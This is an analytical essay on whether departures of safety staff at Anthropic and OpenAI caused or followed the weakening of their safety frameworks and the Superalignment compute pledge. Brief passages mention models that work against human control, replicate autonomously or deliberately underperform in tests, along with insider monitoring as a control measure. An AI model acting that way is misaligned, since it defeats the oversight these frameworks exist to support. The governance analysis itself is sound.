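# Whether safety staff departures cause or follow weakened AI safety commitments

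## The commitments, the departures and the causal question

Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, resigned on 9 February 2026. On 24 February, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. The new version dropped a pledge, first made in 2023, to pause development if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind what its models could do.

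Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) discussed Sharma's exit alongside those of two key members of the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The team worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Both members quit in 2024, saying that OpenAI put financial gain ahead of reducing the dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its safety policy, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, complained that the company was quietly reducing its commitments. The departures may have allowed the commitments to weaken, people may have left because the commitments were already weakening, or something else may have caused both.

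The order of the two dates in February 2026 is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a company settles on a change before publishing it, often well before. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of safety goals that the company has since completed or changed, one goal from the February package is dated 19 February, five days before publication. That is ten days after Sharma resigned, but it shows only when Anthropic had fixed that one piece of text by, and a rewrite of the whole policy is unlikely to have started and finished within ten days. Sharma may therefore have known about the change when he left, or he may have known nothing about it. In his letter to colleagues, which NDTV quoted, he complained of pressures "to set aside what matters most", which fits either possibility.

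Even if he did leave before anyone had decided anything, it would not follow that the decision depended on his absence. Some closeness in time is to be expected anyway, because Anthropic revises its policy often. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists four revisions between September 2023 and February 2026. If Anthropic had spaced them evenly, any resignation in that period would have fallen within four months of a revision.

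### What the two companies promised

The RSP is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as one of if-then commitments. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, the company must have stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic published the first such framework, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. A framework is one form of safety commitment, meaning any public promise by an AI developer about what it will do, fund or refrain from doing for safety. Anthropic wrote its framework voluntarily and can rewrite it, so the people inside the company might matter.

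In version 1.0 of the RSP, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it raised the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above the risk from search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. "Catastrophic" meant on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

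The company committed to test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It set the tests to trigger below the level of real concern, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government the same year, the company called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

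The pledge included a narrow exception from the start. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic widened this exception in the second version. From then on, it could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Sharma resigned, still presented the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read the footnotes would date the weakening of the pledge earlier than someone who read the summary, and would look for departures around that earlier date.

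OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023). It undertook to grade each model, before and after safety measures, from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's capacity to act autonomously. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its grade after safety measures was "medium" or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was "high" or below. In biology and chemistry, for example, "medium" meant that a model gave useful help to existing experts, while "high" covered a model that let anyone with an introductory university course create a known threat. OpenAI also promised tests on versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse, and audits by outside parties. OpenAI (2025) still stated the limits on deployment and development in February 2025, two months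 before it rewrote the framework.

Neither framework gave safety staff a veto. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team would run the tests and write a monthly report, and a Safety Advisory Group would recommend what to do. Leadership appointed that group, made the final decision and could act without consulting it. OpenAI said explicitly that the group could not "filibuster". Only the board could overrule leadership. At Anthropic, the board approved changes to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy.

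Formally, then, a safety researcher could defend a commitment only by persuading someone more senior, but in practice the researcher may have had more influence. Soon after OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, the blogger thezvi observed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it depended on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Someone has to decide how hard to push a model in a test, and whether an ambiguous result counts as "high". If the people who make those decisions leave, the rule can become easier to pass without any change to its wording.

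### How commitments weaken and how staff leave

A company can weaken a commitment by changing its text, as Anthropic did when it dropped the pause pledge. This kind of weakening is the easiest to date because the old and new versions are both public.

A company can also leave a promise unfulfilled. When Anthropic announced its first RSP in 2023, it committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and according to Williams and Freund it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Whether this broke the commitment is arguable, because Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, and it had revised the policy in the meantime. Still, in 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "hoped" to develop the later levels in more detail, which is much softer than its 2023 wording.

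Lapsed enforcement, where a company keeps a rule but stops applying it or applies it late, is harder to spot. OpenAI had committed to publishing safety evaluations of its frontier models, normally at launch, but in early 2025 it released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the safety report. Outsiders noticed because the report was meant to be public. They would have been much less likely to notice a shorter round of internal testing.

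A company can weaken a safety commitment without weakening its conduct. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, which weakened the grounds on which anyone could hold it to a pause. Nine months later, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff onto safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, while several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. The reverse can also happen, when a company keeps a strict written commitment but follows it loosely.

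Departures are just as varied. Safety staff are employees whose main work is safety research, safeguards, risk evaluation or safety policy. Engineers or product staff who leave over safety are a different group, with less direct influence on a framework. Sharma resigned. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 and closed the Superalignment team in May. In July it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning.

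The differences matter because a resignation is the employee's choice, while management decides on dismissals, reassignments and closures. If management removes the defenders of a commitment, it may already have decided to weaken that commitment, and the removal would then be an early step in doing so. Some cases are hard to classify. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over from Mądry, stepped down weeks before OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the same company. He said he wanted to get back to building, but OpenAI was also reorganising its safety work in the same period. A spokesperson said that he had been closely involved in preparing the revision, so it is hard to describe his exit as the loss of an opponent of the new text.

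### Would things have gone otherwise?

Staff departures contributed to the weakening of a commitment if the commitment would have held had the staff stayed. The weakening contributed to the departures if the staff would have stayed had the commitment held.

A departure can be both a result and a cause of the same weakened commitment, because a policy change passes through drafts, arguments and approvals, and people can leave at any point along the way. If the change happened all at once, only one could be true, since an effect cannot come before its cause. For example, management might circulate a draft without the pause pledge. The head of a safety team objects, fails to change the draft and resigns. She would have stayed if the draft had kept the pledge. When the draft reaches the board, nobody presses her objection and the board approves it. If she had been in the room, she would have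 got the pledge restored.

The same loop can run over years and involve different people. A broken promise to one team drives out its leaders, and a year later fewer people are left to defend a different commitment when management reconsiders it. The sequence at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025 roughly fits this pattern, but the fit alone doesn't show that the 2024 departures affected the 2025 text.

Departures and weakened commitments may also both result from competition, without either causing the other. A company worried about its rivals might drop a pledge regardless of who works there, and a researcher worn down by the rushed deadlines and shrinking resources that competition brings might leave even if the pledge stayed in place.

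Three causal accounts could explain the pattern. On the loss-of-advocates account, departures weaken a commitment by removing the people who would have defended it. On the protest account, staff leave because the company has already weakened or broken a commitment, or has decided to. On the common-cause account, a third factor produces both. Candidates from February 2026 include competition and a Pentagon ultimatum over military use of Anthropic's models, which NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* describes. Coincidence is also plausible at companies that rewrite their policies every few months and have many employees who could leave at any time.

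The common-cause account is partly compatible with the other two. Commercial pressure might drive safety staff out, and their absence might then allow the same pressure to change the text of a policy. In that case, competition is the root cause, but the answer to the first counterfactual question is still yes. In practice, the accounts differ on whether the commitment would have survived the pressure if its defenders had stayed.

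A board, a regulator or a safety researcher thinking of quitting would act differently depending on the answer. If losing advocates weakens a commitment, then keeping them and giving them some authority protects it, and a resignation is a warning that comes while there is still time to act. If staff mostly leave in protest at settled decisions, persuading them to stay changes little and might only deprive the public of a signal. On that reading, the signal also comes late. Sharma's resignation would have given outsiders at most fifteen days' notice of a decision that Anthropic had already taken. If outside pressure is the main cause, whether or not the staff stay, then a funding round or a rival's launch might be a better predictor of a commitment's future than a resignation.

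## The view that losing safety advocates lets commitments erode

The idea that an organisation decays faster once its best critics leave predates the AI industry. The economist Albert Hirschman set it out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that when a firm or public service gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Those who care most about quality would complain the hardest, but they are often the first to go if a good alternative exists, and those who remain mind the decline least.

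Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which kept losing freight to lorries without improving. The state covered the losses, so losing the angriest customers did the managers little harm and spared them many complaints. An AI company that can easily hire replacements may be in a similar position when a safety researcher resigns.

Safety researchers can usually find work elsewhere. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work (the effort to make models act as people intend), left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a direct rival. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modelled customer complaints and concluded that people are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have few alternatives. They tested the model on tweets to major US airlines. If employees behave like airline passengers, which is very uncertain, then competition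 between labs for safety researchers makes them more likely to leave than to stay and argue. But Hirschman also thought that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, so a researcher whom rivals want to hire may have unusual influence while she stays.

### How a departure could weaken a commitment

A safety advocate's departure could matter when a company reviews a proposed change to its safety commitments. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a team that wanted to change the Preparedness Framework had to write a case containing the new wording, the evidence for it and the evidence against it. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the case and passed it to leadership. Evidence against a change gets into the case only if someone knows about it and cares enough to write it down. If that person has left, the change looks less controversial to leadership than it is.

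Establishing that a departure let a commitment erode would require dated drafts with their comments. These would have to show that someone's objection kept a change out, and that the change went through after that person left because nobody repeated the objection. If the minutes showed that a colleague did repeat it and leadership overruled him, the departure made no difference.

An empty post could also leave nobody to enforce a rule. The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team a lot of routine work, such as updating a scorecard of each model's risks, forecasting when models would become dangerous and looking for risks that nobody had yet listed. Outsiders can't easily see when such work stops, and insiders may not see it either. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". In a company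 like that, a promise may depend on the one or two people who remember it. Evidence for this would be a task that staff did until the post fell vacant, neglected during the vacancy and resumed under a successor. If the neglect began while someone still held the post, the vacancy can't explain it.

Departures may also change what the remaining staff regard as an acceptable risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, described something like this to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as humans, and only about 16 remained by August. He added that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company.

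In the extreme case, where the 14 who left were the least tolerant of risk among the original 30, their departure would move the midpoint of the group's ranking by risk tolerance from between the 15th and 16th person to between the 22nd and 23rd, though nobody had changed their mind. In reality, the leavers and those who stayed won't have divided so neatly by risk tolerance. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak to the reasons behind all of the resignations, and some of the researchers who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. A headcount therefore can't establish that the group became more tolerant of risk. That would take evidence that it judged similar test results more leniently after the departures than before, or at least a staff survey from each date.

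Finally, successors may feel less bound by a promise they did not make. Someone who argued for a rule and is known for it has a personal stake in keeping it, while a successor can treat it as the previous team's first attempt. Good evidence of this would be a successor proposing a change that the predecessor had refused when both had the same information. Such cases are hard to find because the successor normally has newer information, and a rule written in 2023 about models that did not yet exist may have needed correcting anyway.

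### How much a few insiders can do

All of this assumes that safety staff have some influence to lose. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even a handful of them do. He imagined a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and doesn't take seriously the danger of its models working against human control, though ten of its employees do. These employees have little political capital, and he sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. They can only do things that the company would rather tolerate than fire them for, so their safety measures must take few resources and hardly interfere with anyone else's work. He still thinks that a thoughtful group of ten could substantially reduce the risk compared with having no such group.

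This is a thought experiment, and several people who replied to it thought he was too optimistic. A commenter with experience at Google objected that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, and estimated that the group would probably get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. The commenter also thought that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, though a well-selected ten might. If so, how many people leave matters less than whether the one person with real standing in the company is among them.

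Shlegeris's argument also supports only part of the loss-of-advocates account. It supports the claim that departures weaken enforcement much more than the claim that they change the text of a policy. The ten people he describes protect the company's conduct by quietly building things, such as monitoring for the models that staff use internally, and do not defend public promises. A rule that can stop a launch is burdensome and conspicuous, so people with so little influence could hardly save it from an executive who wanted it gone. They might well keep up a testing routine that nobody else cared about.

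He also expects the effect to depend on how many safety staff a company has. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few, depending on their skills, but he made an exception for Anthropic because he thought many others there would try to implement reasonable safety measures anyway. By that logic, one resignation at Anthropic, even by a team leader such as Mrinank Sharma, should do less damage than one at a company with few safety staff.

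### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 to April 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the best candidate for a commitment that eroded in this way, because there was so much turnover among the people responsible for it in the sixteen months between its first and second versions. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team when OpenAI published the first version. In July 2024 the company moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that this was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it describes the kind of loss that could let a commitment erode.

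Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran it day to day. Schulman left in August. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October after more than six years, partly over limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI broke up his team. Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November and later joined a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment team in May. Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team was supposed to collect recommendations from Superalignment and three other teams.

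The turnover also reached the body that advised the board. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five staff members sat on it alongside several directors: Mądry, Weng, Schulman, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025, only Knight and Pachocki still held the same or similar jobs at the company. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had been running the Safety Advisory Group for about two months. Candela had stepped down about three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had spread the team's work across several other teams. The Decoder named Johannes Heidecke as chief of preparedness when the new version came out.

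OpenAI published that version on 15 April 2025. A comparison of the two texts turns up changes in both directions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four areas with graded limits | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Graded together with chemical and biological ones | A topic for research, with no thresholds |
| Models that survive and replicate on their own | "Critical", the highest grade | A topic for research, with no thresholds |
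| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards no higher than "medium" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Tests during development | Continual, including whenever effective compute more than doubled | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | No longer a priority |
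| What employees can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | Summaries on request, with some limits |
| "Critical" hacking ability | Working attacks on previously unknown flaws in all software | The same in many well-protected critical systems |
| Models that act against their developers | Evidence of alignment for models at "critical" | Safeguards before wide internal use of models with "high" hacking ability |

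OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework attracted the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) opened by reporting that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In 2023 OpenAI had described superhuman persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation states. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covered only risks that met five criteria, one of which was that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

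The new version also raised the threshold for "critical" risk in biology. Under the 2023 version, a model that helped anyone create a known biological threat would have counted as "critical", and OpenAI would have had to reduce that risk before developing the model further. Under the 2025 version, a model that gives such help to people with a basic technical background counts as "high", which restricts its release. A model is now "critical" only if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process without human help.

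OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Some of the other changes are harder to call a weakening. OpenAI abandoned the "medium" limit partly because it had come to think the measurement behind it was flawed. The old method repeated the capability tests on a model after safeguards were added. A model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on such a test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. The new method assesses each safeguard separately, which is probably better science. It is also harder for an outsider to check,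 because the meaning of "sufficiently" depends on the judgement of the people applying it, and those people had changed.

Other parts became clearly stricter. OpenAI listed security controls for "high" models and promised reports on its safeguards. In September 2026 it rated its Astra model "critical" under the lower bar for hacking ability, the first time it had given any model that rating. Infobae reported that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

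Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, but also said he was "overall happy" to see the update. He objected to changes in tests on models specially trained to do better in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. In 2023, OpenAI promised these tests for every misuse risk it tracked. In 2025, it promised to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, and mentioned further training for cases such as a planned release of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The change log does not list this among its reductions, which is presumably why Adler called it quiet.

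### Which mechanisms fit the case

The evidence for the vacancy mechanism is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on 14 April 2025, about three weeks after Candela had stepped down. The company said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. But earlier that year, while Candela still held the post, OpenAI had released Deep Research weeks before its safety report, so a vacancy can't have caused that delay. OpenAI had also cut its safety testing from months to days, according to a *Financial Times* report that Obsolete cites. Heidecke defended the shorter tests and said automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

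Given the scale of the departures, it is plausible that staff came to tolerate more risk, but the new text is poor evidence of this. A more tolerant group might have dropped the drills and the tests on specially trained models, but it would have had less reason to lower the threshold at which hacking ability counts as "critical" or to add research on models that deliberately underperform in tests.

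The idea that successors feel less bound by earlier promises best fits the sequence of events. Mądry ran the team when OpenAI made the promises, and Candela worked closely on the version that changed them. But no one has shown that Mądry refused any of these changes, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative from the start. A second version after sixteen months would not have been surprising under any head of Preparedness.

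It isn't known whether the draft met fewer objections than it would have a year earlier. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers" for their contributions without naming any of them. OpenAI's rules required the Safety Advisory Group to review the draft, but the company has identified only one of the group's members, Agarwal.

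### Does advice matter if executives decide?

One objection is that none of these people could have stopped the revision. Leadership, defined in both versions as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, kept the final say. OpenAI's newer version omits a 2023 commitment to consult the board about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group. If Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to remove persuasion from the framework, a few more people arguing to keep it might have changed nothing.

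The timing of the first framework strengthens the objection. Kokotajlo told Goldman that three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats in November 2023, after the board fired Altman and he returned. They had far more formal power than any researcher, yet OpenAI published the stricter version of its framework the following month. The company may have written most of it before the directors left, but it still made the promises after they were gone.

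Proponents of this view reply that executives choose between options that other people prepare. Under the 2023 procedure, staff wrote the proposed text and assembled the evidence, and the chair of the advisory group drafted the next steps for leadership. The group can also cause delay by asking for deeper tests before it makes a recommendation, and a few extra weeks of testing close to a launch date may be enough to change a plan. The chief executive can override all this, but the board can see the process and reverse the decision, so an override carries some political risk. Even after executives settle a rule, they still depend on staff to run the tests.

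This reply is more convincing for some of the April 2025 changes than for others. The drills, the outside audits and the tests on specially trained models were procedural promises that took relatively few resources and needed somebody to organise them. A respected head of Preparedness who cared about them could plausibly have kept them going, much as Shlegeris imagines his ten insiders doing. The clause about competitors and the removal of persuasion affected what OpenAI could release and when. Leadership had its own reasons to care about that, so an adviser's objection would probably have counted for less.

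Safety advocates who stay may not be heard, either. Kokotajlo said there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. If he was right, the company could lose the benefit of its critics even before they left.

No published evidence shows that Mądry, Weng, Schulman or Brundage opposed any of the April 2025 changes, or would have blocked one by staying in post. Mądry was still at OpenAI when it revised the framework. He left in May 2026 and returned that October. But he had already lost his authority over the framework by the time of the revision, so the question in his case is whether an objection from the head of Preparedness would have carried more weight than one from a researcher on another team. Existing records may partly answer this. Under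 the 2023 rules, the case for each change, including the evidence against it, should have gone to the advisory group, and the board and OpenAI's staff should have been able to read the group's decisions.

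## The view that staff leave in protest at decisions already taken

On the protest account, departures cluster around weakened commitments because many of the people leaving are safety researchers who objected when their company broke a promise and resigned when objecting failed. Hirschman calls the objection "voice" and the resignation "exit." These resignations can't have caused the breach because they came after it.

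A departure counts as a protest in this sense only if it comes after a failed objection to weakening a safety commitment. Management first decides to weaken the commitment or stops honouring it. Someone on the safety staff objects internally without success, then leaves and may explain why in public.

Most of the evidence for this sequence stays inside the company. There should be a dated draft or budget for the decision, and records showing that the company supplied less than it had promised. Emails, requests or minutes should document the objection, and ideally a named and dated refusal would show that it failed. The useful date for the exit is the day the employee decided to go, which may be weeks before the announcement. It also helps to know when any job offer arrived. If a researcher accepts a post elsewhere in March and first hears of a decision in April, she isn't leaving because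 of that decision.

Outsiders often have only the public explanation for a departure, which is weak evidence by itself. Former staff may prefer to cite principle when they left for a better job, or may have reasons to keep quiet when they did leave on principle. An explanation is much stronger evidence if it matches an objection the person made before leaving.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a good test of the protest account because there is at least some evidence for every step.

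### The promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI also said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

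The plan depended on that computing power because the team wanted to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human at alignment work, and then run it on a vast scale. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

Later in the same announcement, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to solving the problem over "the next four years". This fixed the amount as of July 2023, so if OpenAI had doubled its computing power within a year, the promised amount would have fallen to 10% of the total. The law professor Peter Salib missed this limit when he wrote that OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team (*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, 2024).

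OpenAI also promised the 20% for work on the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20%.

The schedule was even vaguer. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team. One of them told him that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

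The team lasted ten months. If the promise meant 20% every year, the team should have had that share from the start. If it meant 5% a year, OpenAI should have supplied about 4% by the time it closed the team. Under the back-loaded schedule, OpenAI could have supplied less than 2% and still been on track, with 14% to 17% to come in the final year, and nobody could have proved a breach before July 2027.

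### The refused requests

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. That doesn't quite establish that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was open to many readings. What happened when the team asked for more is better evidence.

OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and the sources said the team's share fell far short of the promise. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, for new projects. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

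A plan to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year could also explain why the company turned down early requests, but it would presumably have told the team about that schedule, and on this account it didn't. The team did complete some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

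On the protest view, these requests show people objecting through normal channels and failing, and the source for the refusals named the executive who delivered them. But this evidence is second-hand. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to him. He had no figures for the quarterly budgets, so his article can't show how large the team's shortfall was under each reading of the promise.

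### The failed removal of Sam Altman

Sutskever sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023. He voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news, but the staff rebelled and Altman was back in charge within days. By then Sutskever had changed sides. On 20 November, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he deeply regretted his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He was threatening the directors who had removed Altman, so he can't have been protesting Altman's treatment of the Superalignment team.

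Sutskever lost his board seat and, according to Kahn, never returned to work, though he formally remained an employee until the following May. Some reports said he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after November. Any effects of his absence would therefore have begun in November, six months before he announced his departure.

Five sources said that the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse after November and that, with Sutskever gone, the team had no member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. Their explanation matches the loss-of-advocates account, even though this case seems to fit the protest account best. Another source said that the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

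Both versions could be true if the team was short of computing power in the autumn and shorter still in the spring. If the company refused the team's requests just as often while Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, led it, then even an unusually powerful advocate could not make the company keep its promise. If the refusals came mostly after he lost his influence, the promise might have held for longer had he kept it. A quarterly record of the team's requests and their outcomes would largely settle the question.

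This might not settle the question completely. Executives may have become less generous towards the team because Sutskever, its leader, had just tried to remove Altman. In that case the failed dismissal was the cause, and a replacement for Sutskever would have met the same refusal.

### Three departures and a closure

Kokotajlo quit first, in April 2024. He was a governance researcher, not one of the leaders whose requests for computing power OpenAI had turned down. He told Vox, in a remark Kahn quotes, that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He told Goldman that he was worried about the company's culture and already considering leaving before November 2023, and that the loss of the three safety-focused directors that month "sort of sealed the deal". He felt that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "consolidating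 power" since then, but admitted that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

Sutskever's exit became public on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". On 19 June he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024). In an October 2025 deposition reported by the technology news site CTech, he explained his departure by saying that he had "a big new vision" that seemed to suit a new company better.

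Of the three, Sutskever is the hardest to describe as leaving in protest at a broken commitment. His parting statement is weak evidence, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticised the company could lose their shares. But his deposition, more than a year later, also presents his departure mainly as the start of something new.

Leike's resignation is the easiest to explain on this view. He resigned in the same week as Sutskever and gave his reasons on Friday 17 May, according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, until "we reached a breaking point". He said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind"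 and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that its research was getting harder.

Leike said the disagreement came first, the shortage became acute over some months, and he resigned last. Five of Kahn's sources supported his account. Their support isn't fully independent, because they may have been his colleagues and they spoke after he published his version. Still, they added details he hadn't given, including how the refusals worked and who delivered them.

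On the day Leike gave his reasons, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told the roughly 25 people still on it that it would reassign them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described this as moving the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

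Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. In the passages that Kahn quotes, they did not say whether the company had kept the 20% promise. Their reply suggests that the executives may have made the refusals because they had come to think the Superalignment team's research was a poor use of scarce chips, rather than because they were indifferent to safety. That would explain why they weakened the commitment, but they would still have weakened it before Leike left.

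### One weakening before the exits and another after

If Kahn's sources and Leike are right, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise of computing power when the team's leaders resigned. A resignation in May can't have caused OpenAI to reject requests over the previous months. The protest account explains this better than the loss-of-advocates account does, although Sutskever had in practice been gone since November.

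The closure is different because it followed the resignations. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem, not to the team, so it could have closed the team and still kept the promise. But the closure removed the group with the most reason to keep asking for the computing power, when the promise still had more than three years to run.

It is unclear whether OpenAI would have closed the team if Leike had stayed. Management may have closed it so quickly because both leaders had left, in which case their departure contributed to a second weakening of safety commitments. Or management may already have planned to merge the team into the rest of the research division, and Leike may have known. The closure would then be part of what he was protesting against, even though it happened after he left. A dated reorganisation plan would show which explanation is correct.

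Schulman had a background in alignment work and stayed until August, so OpenAI could have put him in charge of the existing team, but it chose another structure. That makes the explanation that the team closed only because its advocates had left less convincing.

The departures continued after the closure. Goldman reports that Schulman and seven other researchers, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato, left after the May resignations. Their departures were part of the fall Kokotajlo described, from about 30 AGI safety staff to about 16. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated it and that it was "just people sort of individually giving up".

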